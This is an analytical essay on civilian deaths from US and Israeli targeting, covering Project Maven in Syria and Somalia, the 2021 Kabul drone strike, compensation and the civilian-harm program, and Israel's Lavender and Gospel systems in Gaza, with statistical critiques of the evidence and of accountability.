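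Having troops nearby did not prevent the error. In one respect their presence helped cause it, since the van looked dangerous only because American soldiers were at the end of the road. A raiding party that stays for a few hours can do little of what a long-term garrison does. This one had no informants to ask about the van, and it left nobody behind to examine the wreck or take a statement from the survivor.

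The Pentagon's review, dated June 2020, did not make up for this. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons in the van, but the reviewers could not determine what had exploded. Nothing indicates that they visited the site. A defense official had said that, according to initial reports, the van fired on US helicopters, but an official acknowledged in a 2020 email that it had not. The reviewers questioned the truthfulness of the people NPR had interviewed, but apparently contacted none of them. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex on any intelligence that the men were fighters, but US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later found no record of one. The command judged the claim of civilian casualties "not credible."

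Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the review considered whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, but did not properly assess whether they had killed civilians by mistake. Troops who act reasonably can still kill civilians by mistake. Their reasonable conduct is a defense for them, but it is no reason to deny that the dead were civilians or to refuse their families compensation. By treating the men as enemies, the Pentagon both cleared its troops and dismissed the compensation claim.

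The Zomia Center, a nonprofit that represents Barakat, later gave the Pentagon receipts showing that he had been taking olives to a press in the days before the raid. In 2024 Central Command told NPR that it was close to finishing a second review, which would make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians. Shabibi reports that the military never released the results. Barakat can no longer work. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026, so neither he nor his lawyer could raise it during the second review.

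### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an airfield that US special operations forces used in their campaign against the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The first users thought the software was useless and disconnected it. Over time, with help from a contractor, they found that it could sometimes detect people and vehicles, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's higher-profile wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake "weren't as high." The risks were lower for the program, but a mistaken strike was as dangerous for people in Somalia as it would have been anywhere else.

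In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, published Shabibi's analysis of what happened to civilians after Maven arrived. Airwars compiles local reports and official statements about each alleged US strike and records a minimum and a maximum number of civilian deaths. Shabibi compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the numbers of strikes and deaths, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

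| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect deadlier strikes, but the evidence for that increase in risk is weak. If the shares in the last row mean about 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

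The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad inclusion criteria, which help trackers catch covert American strikes, can also lead them to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions over almost 19 years. Shabibi's two minimums total 104 deaths in only four years, more than the low end of that estimate. The new analysis must therefore include more doubtful cases or draw on revised records. The comparison can still be valid if Airwars applied the same criteria before and after, but the totals are less certain than the word "minimum" suggests.

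Even with perfect counts, Maven would be only one of several possible causes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities," which removed an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes. A US intelligence source told The Intercept (2023) that commanders in the task force responsible for drone attacks competed for high body counts. Strike numbers were already climbing sharply by the end of March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived.

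Shabibi's "before" period combines about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new, looser ones, so the rule change probably explains some of the apparent effect of Maven. A fairer test would compare only those nine months with the period that followed, because the looser rules were in force throughout both. The "after" period is also flawed, because it starts when the software arrived in Somalia and includes the time when its users had unplugged it.

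Maven could still have contributed to the rise in civilian deaths. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster, and more strikes killed more people even where each strike was no more dangerous. But the headline of the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests a causal link that the data can't establish. Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is sound. It is also a fair reply to the Palantir spokesperson who told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

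The military could settle much of this by listing the strikes in which it used Maven, but it keeps that information classified and may not always know itself. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for US strikes in Iraq that month. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement about particular strikes. One of the dead was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been used. The Pentagon eventually confirmed one civilian death. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that al-Rawi's family received a two-line letter of condolence that did not explicitly accept responsibility.

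### The withdrawal from Somalia

In December 2020, President Trump ordered nearly all of the roughly 700 US troops in Somalia to leave, and they were gone by mid-January 2021. US troops based in neighboring countries still visited to train Somali forces, and any strikes in this period were carried out from outside the country. President Biden sent several hundred troops back in 2022.

These figures do not show whether strikes in Somalia became more dangerous to civilians when US troops were away, even though the enemy and the air force were the same before, during and after the withdrawal. Shabibi's comparison ends in December 2019, a year before the troops left, so withdrawal cannot explain the rise in deaths. The United States declared only 31 strikes in Somalia between Biden's inauguration in January 2021 and November 2023, too few to reveal a change in the danger to civilians.

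Even while American troops were in Somalia, they were also absent from many of the places they struck. Most strikes hit areas under al-Shabaab's control, where Americans could not check a target in person or return the next day to count the dead. A base at Baledogle was of little help to families in those areas, for whom the attacker was effectively over the horizon the whole time.

### Luul Dahir Mohamed's family

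On April 1, 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam, accepted a ride in a pickup truck near El Buur in central Somalia. Several of the men in it belonged to al-Shabaab. A US drone attacked the truck and killed both of them. Maven had arrived in the country four months earlier, but no public evidence connects it to this strike. The Pentagon's investigation, which The Intercept obtained and published in 2023, describes errors by people watching video.

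A special operations strike cell had followed the truck from above and logged each "adult male" who got in or out. Its members argued over whether there were four or five passengers. Somali officials later put the number at seven. The cell mistook Luul for a man and did not see her daughter, Mariam. After the first missile hit the truck, Luul ran down the road with Mariam. The cell saw a single "survivor" and fired again. Luul's brother Qasim found her body about 200 feet from the truck, still holding Mariam. The next day, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians.

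The task force appointed one of its own officers to investigate. He found that the strike had killed a woman and a child, blamed time pressure above all, and noted that some members of the cell had no experience analyzing drone video. He also concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. Sarah Harrison, a Pentagon lawyer at the time, told The Intercept that policy still required "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed, and wondered why nobody had reassessed this before the second missile. The military held no one accountable. If it assigned people with no experience to analyze the video, its procedures were part of the problem, and following them was a poor reason to excuse everyone, including whoever made the assignments.

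AFRICOM did not admit the deaths publicly until April 2019, and blamed a "reporting error" for the delay. Abubakar Dahir Mohamed, another of Luul's brothers, heard of the admission and wrote to Somalia's justice ministry that month to ask for help getting compensation. Four days later he wrote to AFRICOM through its website's contact page. When the command created an online form for reporting civilian casualties, he filled that in too. He received no reply.

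In *‘Killed us twice’*, an Al Jazeera report from September 2025, Gabobe explains why few other families would get even that far. The form is in English, which most Somalis do not read, and al-Shabaab restricts internet access and smartphones in the areas where most strikes happen. AFRICOM told Al Jazeera that it had considered communicating with the victims' representatives more appropriate. But Humanus, the legal organization that represents Luul's family, took the case only in 2023, four years after Abubakar's first message.

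The Pentagon budgets $3 million a year for ex gratia payments in such cases, but The Intercept (2024) found from the Pentagon's own report that it made none in 2022. In December 2023, 14 Somali and 10 international organizations asked the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, to make amends to the family. In September 2025, AFRICOM confirmed in a letter to Humanus that a US attack had killed Luul and Mariam, but said that a condolence payment was "not feasible."

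This family had advantages that most victims of a distant strike lack. The military had video of the attack, had investigated it and admitted the deaths, and Abubakar could write to it in English from Mogadishu. No algorithm made it unclear who had made the decision. Still, AFRICOM did not answer the family and then would not pay them.

Humanus also represents the Kusow family, whose home in the southern town of Jilib was hit by a US missile in February 2020. AFRICOM first announced that it had killed a terrorist. In another letter, in September 2025, it acknowledged that the strike had killed one civilian and injured three. Both families can at least cite an official finding. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. By December 3, 2026, AFRICOM had declared 106 strikes in Somalia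 for the year.

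## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On August 29, 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. No public source shows that AI had any part in it, so the case suggests how much can go wrong through distance and human error alone.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) attributes the error to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes. Nobody outside the Pentagon can rule AI out entirely, because the full investigation is classified and American forces were already using Maven elsewhere. Crootof worries that AI would let armies make the same mistake faster and more often.

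### An aid worker's errands

The strike cell that chose the target was in Qatar. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* describes it as an over-the-horizon cell assigned to stop terrorist plots against the evacuation. US troops still held Kabul's airport, but the Taliban had taken the city, so neither soldiers at the airport nor analysts in Qatar could go across town to make inquiries in person.

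Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, had killed more than 170 Afghans and 13 American troops outside the airport, according to The Intercept (2023). The cell was looking for the next bomber.

Zemari Ahmadi, 40, was an electrical engineer at Nutrition and Education International (NEI), an American food charity. He spent the day driving colleagues to work and unloading water canisters, and drones watched him for about eight hours. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Misidentified target causes deaths of innocent Kabul residents*, an entry in a database of reparations cases, reports that analysts saw several men load large bundles into the car and took the bundles for explosives meant for the airport. Ahmadi then drove home, where the missile hit the car. CIVIC, an organization that works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, three of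 his children, a cousin and five other young relatives, the youngest of them two years old.

Long surveillance can make analysts much more certain without giving them much evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has a 1 percent chance of carrying a bomb, and that a bomber is one and a half times as likely as a charity's driver to do each of five things, such as loading something heavy. Seeing all five should raise the chance to about 7 percent, even if they are independent. An analyst who already suspects the driver may judge each one to be four times as likely for a bomber, which would raise the chance to about 91 percent. Another hour of the same video would push the figure higher. The analyst needs a different kind of evidence, such as the name of the driver's employer.

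KabulNow's *US fails to compensate family* (2023) recounts that the military first said Ahmadi was an ISIS-K militant. A New York Times investigation showed that he was not, and 19 days after the strike, on September 17, the Pentagon admitted its mistake. AFRICOM took a year to admit that it had killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter in Somalia, and Central Command has never publicly accepted that the men in the van at Barisha were civilians. The admission in Kabul probably came faster because reporters could still photograph the house and question the neighbors, which they can rarely do in territory held by al-Shabaab. Better checks by the military probably had little to do with it.

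### The inspector general's review

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin assigned the investigation to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had no direct connection to operations in Afghanistan. His team interviewed 29 people and reviewed the intelligence and communications that the strike cell had on the day. On November 3, 2021, he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021). He also cited the heightened threat (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

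The drone's video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Said's investigators found this on replay, but CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that nobody noticed the child in real time. Image-recognition software might have helped, since it does not get tired and can search the whole picture at once. But it would not have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was carrying a bomb, and a crew convinced of that might have fired anyway.

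Said found no violation of the law of war and called the strike "an honest mistake." Criminal law mostly punishes attackers for what they intend, and these attackers thought they were stopping a bomber. But an honest belief is not enough legally if the attacker skipped a feasible check. A senior defense official told the Associated Press (2021) that Said had also found that the cell took prudent measures to prevent civilian deaths. Outsiders cannot test that finding, because the public got only a one-page summary and, as The Intercept (2021) noted, Said did not share the specific intelligence behind the decision.

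The Pentagon's investigator recommended no punishment and left discipline to the chain of command. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, with no individual conduct that amounted to criminal negligence, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The military punished no one. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability," according to The News International's *Afghan family rebuilds far from home after US drone strike*.

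The strike left a responsibility gap even though no learning machine was involved. If ten people each make a small error, perhaps none of them deserves prison. But military discipline doesn't require a crime, as Filler's example of the sleeping Navy captain shows. Someone designed the strike cell's procedures, and someone was responsible for making sure its members talked to one another. If an inspector general blamed that process for ten deaths, it is hard to see why the officers in charge of it shouldn't at least be reprimanded.

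### Can a distant crew afford to wait?

Defenders of remote warfare reasonably argue that distance makes soldiers more careful. A soldier at a checkpoint has seconds to decide whether a suspicious car is a threat, and may die if he wrongly lets it approach. A drone crew won't be hurt if it misjudges the car, so it can keep watching, ask a lawyer, or let the car go. The hurried attack on the van at Barisha, with American soldiers just up the road, supports this argument.

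The crew's own safety made little difference in Kabul because other people were in danger. Suppose a second bomb would have killed 183 people, roughly as many as the first, and the strike would kill ten. A simple count of lives favors striking whenever the chance of a bomb is above about 5.5 percent, so even the careful analyst who arrived at 7 percent would fire. The law of war does not allow this calculation, since it requires an attacker in doubt to treat a person as a civilian. But three days after a massacre, an officer in Qatar would have been as tempted to rely on it as one at the airport gate.

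Crews can also feel rushed when they are in no danger themselves. The officer who investigated Luul's death put time pressure first among the causes, though her truck posed no threat to the people watching it.

Waiting helps only if the crew learns something new. Eight hours was enough time to identify the driver, Ahmadi. He worked for an American charity, and his brother Emal had worked directly with the US military and had applied for evacuation. If the cell had learned the driver's name, an American could probably have vouched for him over the phone. An informant in the neighborhood might have supplied the name in minutes, but the cell had only the video and whatever intelligence had first made it suspicious.

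Distance therefore seems to reduce mistakes made out of fear but do little to prevent mistaken identity. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

### The survivors' negotiations

Emal Ahmadi's young daughter Malika died in the strike. The day after the Pentagon's admission, he told the Associated Press that he wanted an investigation into who fired, punishment for those responsible, money, and relocation to another country. UNB carried the interview in *Afghan survivors of US drone strike*.

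The family had better representation than most. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented both the family and NEI, which wanted amends for its employee's relatives and safety for its own staff. The ACLU's *Food Aid Organization Asks Pentagon to Help Family Members, Staff, and Survivors* (2021) records that NEI's representatives met Pentagon officials on October 14, 2021, to discuss what the government could do. The government promised a condolence payment and relocation to the United States.

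In December, Emal's brother Romal, who had lost three children, told CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, that the family had received many pledges but no money and was still in Afghanistan. CGTN added that the Pentagon had cited the absence of US troops there as an obstacle. The withdrawal, which had made it hard to check on Ahmadi, therefore seems to have also delayed help for his family.

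Relocation took more than a year. Romal, Emal, their wives and a surviving child now live in the United States, along with two babies born since, according to Drop Site's *Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S*. In August 2023, on the strike's second anniversary, the ACLU was still representing survivors and NEI employees who were trying to get out.

The US government had not paid the promised money by May 2023. According to an article on Progressive Hub, relatives in America were by then struggling with rent and utility bills, and a volunteer had started a fundraiser for them. The absence of US troops from Afghanistan hardly explains a failure to pay people living in the United States. Drop Site's later account still describes the payment only as promised, and there seems to be no public record that the government has paid.

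Emal made four requests of the US government. It investigated the strike but kept most of the investigation secret, and it eventually relocated several relatives. It punished nobody and apparently has not paid compensation, even though the family had an American employer, experienced lawyers and a full public admission of error.

### How ex gratia payments work

The survivors had little influence over payment because American law leaves the decision to the military. Congress authorized these payments in section 1213 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, which is now the only authority to pay for deaths, injuries or property damage caused by US forces' use of force. Under interim rules from June 2020, commanders are to consider whether a payment would be appropriate and consistent with the mission.

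The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes a payment as an expression of sympathy or goodwill that supports the mission. According to the report, the law does not require a payment, and a payment does not admit wrongdoing and is not meant to compensate anyone for a loss. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.)

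A payment of this kind makes most sense for an army that stays. Troops who will patrol a village next week need its goodwill, and a commander who pays a bereaved father may face fewer roadside bombs and get more information. Although the father's loss is just as great when the strike comes from another country, a force that never meets him gains much less from paying him.

Payments to victims' families are small. After a US gunship killed 42 people at a Doctors Without Borders hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, the Obama administration offered families of the dead $6,000, according to ProPublica. The Pentagon sets aside $3 million a year, enough for 500 such payments, but it made none in 2022, and its latest casualty report gives no total for any year. A family that receives nothing has no obvious court to go to because, as Crootof points out, neither international nor American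 law provides a remedy for accidental civilian harm. Some reformers therefore want to make payment compulsory.

### The civilian-harm program

ProPublica reports that the Kabul deaths, together with a New York Times series on other airstrikes, pushed Austin to order the reforms that became the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program. Its plan, published in August 2022, had 11 objectives and 133 actions. At its height, the program employed just under 200 people, with a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon and teams inside the regional commands. It cost around $80 million a year.

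Parts of the plan appear to address Said's findings. It called for red teams to argue against the prevailing view of a target, so that a strike cell would have to defend its reading of the evidence. Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and added it to mission rehearsals. Other specialists would map where civilians lived and moved, and keep no-strike lists of schools and hospitals.

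The program also tried to get around the problem of distance after a strike. At a workshop in November 2024, Central Command presented its first interview with a person harmed by its operations under the new system. The center had advised the command on how to question a traumatized witness and had put it in touch with nongovernmental organizations. The interview suggests that a military without troops in a country can still talk to victims if it assigns someone to do so.

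Progress was slow even before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026) judged that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. The committee in charge did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, in the plan's final year. ProPublica mentions critics who thought the law of war already protected civilians and feared that more oversight would make commanders hesitate.

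Early in 2025 the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked commanders to choose among cutting 65 percent of the civilian-protection program's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the program. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes the replies. Nine commands chose the first option, the least damaging. The commands for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three and asked to keep the whole program. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, the mistake its forces had made in Kabul.

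Hegseth cut the program anyway, without announcing a formal decision. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time, and Central Command's team had shrunk from either 10 or 16 people, depending on the account, to one. The Army stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm reports that was on schedule to open in October 2025. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer comply with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires it to have.

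On January 30, 2025, President Trump also replaced President Biden's 2022 policy on direct action against terrorist targets with the one from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Current and former officials told ProPublica that his administration had also lowered the rank needed to authorize lethal force and widened the categories of people the military may target. A red team matters more under looser rules because fewer other people can stop a bad strike.

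The center's staff fell from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, a cut of more than three-quarters, though the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) puts it at "approximately two thirds." The center has turned to AI for some of its work. It built a layer of civilian data for the maps in Maven Smart System and a prototype AI assistant. In an Army exercise, staff using the assistant needed 97 percent less time to validate information about the civilian environment.

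This could help, because a targeting officer is more likely to notice a school if it appears on the map. But the 97 percent figure measures speed, and the report gives no error rate. Someone also has to keep the data current and object when a target looks wrong. Officials say in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) that the military keeps the remaining staff out of investigations into major incidents.

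### The Pentagon's count for 2025

In August 2026 the Pentagon reported to Congress that its operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in three airstrikes in Yemen that April. For 2024, it had counted two dead and two injured (Al-Monitor, 2026). One of the three strikes hit the port of Ras Isa and killed 80 people. Another hit a migrant detention center near Saada. The report's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured there, but its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The total of 153 deaths is correct only if the table's figures are.

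Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) puts the toll of the whole Yemen campaign at 224 or more, in at least 30 incidents. Airwars and the Pentagon nearly agree on the strikes that the Pentagon accepts. Airwars counts at least 84 dead at Ras Isa, against the official 80, and slightly fewer in Sanaa than the official five. The gap between their totals comes mostly from incidents that the Pentagon has not confirmed. Airwars had referred all three accepted strikes to the military, which suggests that the official count depends heavily on outsiders.

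Investigators did not visit the sites or interview witnesses in any of the three cases, because the areas were contested. The same report also describes a 2018 operation in Iraq in which American ground forces took part and eight civilians died. The military had evidence from site visits and interviews in that case, but still took years to acknowledge the deaths.

Better use of old footage can make up for some of this. In 2025, seven years after the strike that killed Luul and Mariam, AFRICOM reviewed the video using new methods and extra interviews, and concluded that a teenage boy had also died. It did so only after civil society groups sent in information.

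The Pentagon decided that ex gratia payments were "not appropriate" for any of the three strikes in Yemen, and gave no reason. At the Kunduz rate of $6,000 per death, payments for 153 deaths would have cost $918,000, less than a third of the annual fund.

The report praises the department's "strong record of compliance with the law of war." In *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), Human Rights Watch replied that the strikes on Ras Isa and Saada should be investigated as possible war crimes, and that 18 incidents were still open. Officials interviewed for *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) were harsher, particularly about the report's finding that American attacks on alleged drug boats had killed no civilians. Those attacks killed more than 120 people in 2025, none of whom the Pentagon counted as civilians.

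The program may get some of its staff back. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time employees, whose work would include investigations and payments to victims. The commanders whom Hegseth had overruled supported him. But the United States sent no delegation that September when a multinational group on protecting civilians, an effort it had co-founded, met at NATO headquarters, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

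## Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza, from 2023

After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) wanted to strike tens of thousands of men in Gaza. Analysts in Qatar had watched a single man in Kabul for eight hours and still misidentified him. Intelligence officers who served in Gaza say that their commanders decided how far they should trust the machine, whereas participants in the experiments on deference decided for themselves.

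### Scores for people, suggestions for buildings

Lavender scores people, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets. Much of the public knowledge about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Dwoskin (2024) later described both systems in the Washington Post article *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*.

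Developers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which features these men shared and searched for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. A man's score might rise because he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changed phones or addresses often, or appeared in Hamas files.

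Like any pattern-of-life comparison, the score measures resemblance, so it can flag people who only resemble militants. According to +972's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defense workers, relatives of militants, and people who used a phone that a militant had once owned. One source said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, Lavender learned to treat civil servants' calling patterns as suspicious.

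Someone sets a threshold score, and everyone above it becomes a candidate target. An analyst then reviews the name. Tracking software such as "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when the man reaches home, and another program estimates how many civilians are in the house. If the estimate is within the permitted limit, the strike can go ahead.

Gospel draws on satellite images, intercepted messages and social media to find tunnels, rockets and other military sites. The Post describes an algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide where it had dug to bury a rocket. Such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst is supposed to vet each suggestion before a senior officer adds it to the target bank, the army's list of places and people to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had sometimes produced 50 targets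 a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day in 2021.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* reports that the IDF struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day, compared with between 103 and 122 a day in the 2014 war. Software can't account for all of that increase. Half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets," mostly high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the army hit these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, a purpose people had chosen years before Gospel existed.

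### Watching Gaza from outside

Israel withdrew its settlers and permanent garrison from Gaza in 2005. It kept control of the airspace and coast, and its troops returned for several wars, but they no longer patrolled regularly. The army relied heavily on drones, aircraft, underground seismic monitors and intercepted calls. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, says in Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* that the air force ran out of targets in 2014 and 2021. The air force then prepared a bank of tens of thousands of targets for the next war.

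The absence of a garrison only partly explains this reliance on software, since the IDF still had informants. "B.," a senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 that Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas members before the war. A garrison might have identified more of them, but the army had previously reserved strikes on family homes for senior commanders, so it had little need for the junior members' names.

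Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that built the tools, had also cut Arabic specialists. The Post reports that by October 2023, 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier. An internal audit found that some of the unit's language software missed important slang. An experienced analyst found Hamas's plan to break through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The army could have kept more Arabic speakers and listened to its analysts without sending anyone back into Gaza.

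Ground troops returned in late October 2023, but soldiers fighting through a city don't get to know its residents as a garrison does over years. The IDF reportedly set up checkpoints where cameras scanned the faces of displaced people. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin points out that such a system can identify a man but can't determine whether he is a civilian.

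Distance also affected estimates of civilian deaths. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate the number of civilians in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building got a green light and went to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and adults whose batteries had died. For example, if only four in ten people had a working phone, a district still 60 percent full would appear 24 percent full, and its buildings would get a green light. The soldier thought that calling residents to see if they were home would have been slower but more accurate.

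### What six intelligence officers described

Abraham's investigation relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. All six spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their claims.

They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping permission to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, confirming that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check would not catch cases where a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother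 or some other man, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

The officers also described fixed limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. The table compares these limits with earlier Israeli and American practice. The 2014 figure comes from Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, in the Post, and the American figures come from a US general quoted by +972.

| Campaign | Target | Civilian deaths permitted |
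|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2023 | Junior operative | Up to 15 or 20, depending on the officer asked |
| Gaza, 2023 | Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100, on several occasions |
| Gaza, 2014 | Senior militant | 1 |
| US war on the Islamic State | Low-level commander | Typically 0 |
| US hunt for Osama bin Laden | Bin Laden | 30 |

The six accounts are not fully consistent. One officer said the limit was 20 for most of his service, while B. said it fell from 15 to five after a week and then rose again. Another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was nearly over when the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. They may have served in different units at different times. The figure of 37,000 is not a count of strikes, let alone of deaths.

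The error rate is just as uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 7 to 13 percent. The rate at the peak was probably higher. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had identified all of them, a list of 37,000 would include 7,000 other people, or 19 percent. Many of those could be members of Islamic Jihad, but Lavender must also have missed some Hamas members, and each one it missed means one more person on the list was not in Hamas.

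### The denial and the dispute over seconds

The IDF rejects this account. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the IDF used no AI system to predict whether a person was a terrorist. In a longer statement, last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must examine each target independently, a second intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. It also says that neither system may be the sole basis for a target, and that the army must weigh civilian harm for each strike separately, not by category.

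Some of this is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers said earlier. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI center described a machine that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said officers then set a threshold for attack. In November 2023 the army's spokesperson advertised Gospel as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace." Nine senior Israeli and American security officials later told the New York Times that Israel had used AI to draw up lists of potential airstrike targets, according to Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*.

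Even if the rest of the denial is true, it may not answer the officers, because it sets out what the rules require and the officers described what people did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two versions partly compatible, since in both, software does the initial screening and a person confirms the result. They differ over how much work the person did. The IDF has published no review times, error rates or thresholds that would settle this, and Sylvia wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

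Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that reviews lasted only seconds. Citing the Post, they conclude that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The Post's report supports them only in part. It gives review times between three minutes and five hours, far longer than 20 seconds. But according to the Post, the army also cut the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained colleagues attacked people with no confirmation at all, and another source said that at times the only check was whether the target was male.

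Practice most likely varied widely. Reviews were probably substantive for senior targets, in careful units and in later months, while many junior targets in the first weeks probably got almost no review. Commanders' thresholds and short reviews are compatible explanations. +972's sources described both, and said that reviews became short because commanders had accepted the error rate.

### Who chose the threshold

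B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors were shouting for more. In an invented example, 10,000 people score above 90, and 5 percent of them are civilians. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 10,000 people who resemble militants less closely, and 25 percent of these are civilians. The list now contains 3,000 civilians instead of 500 because someone lowered the threshold, while the software and the analysts stayed the same.

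This makes the responsibility gap narrower than the one Matthias described. Nobody could have predicted which man Lavender would misidentify next, but a commander who had seen the sample knew roughly how many errors to expect, and could have raised the threshold or ordered longer reviews. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions about the software, and said that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules."

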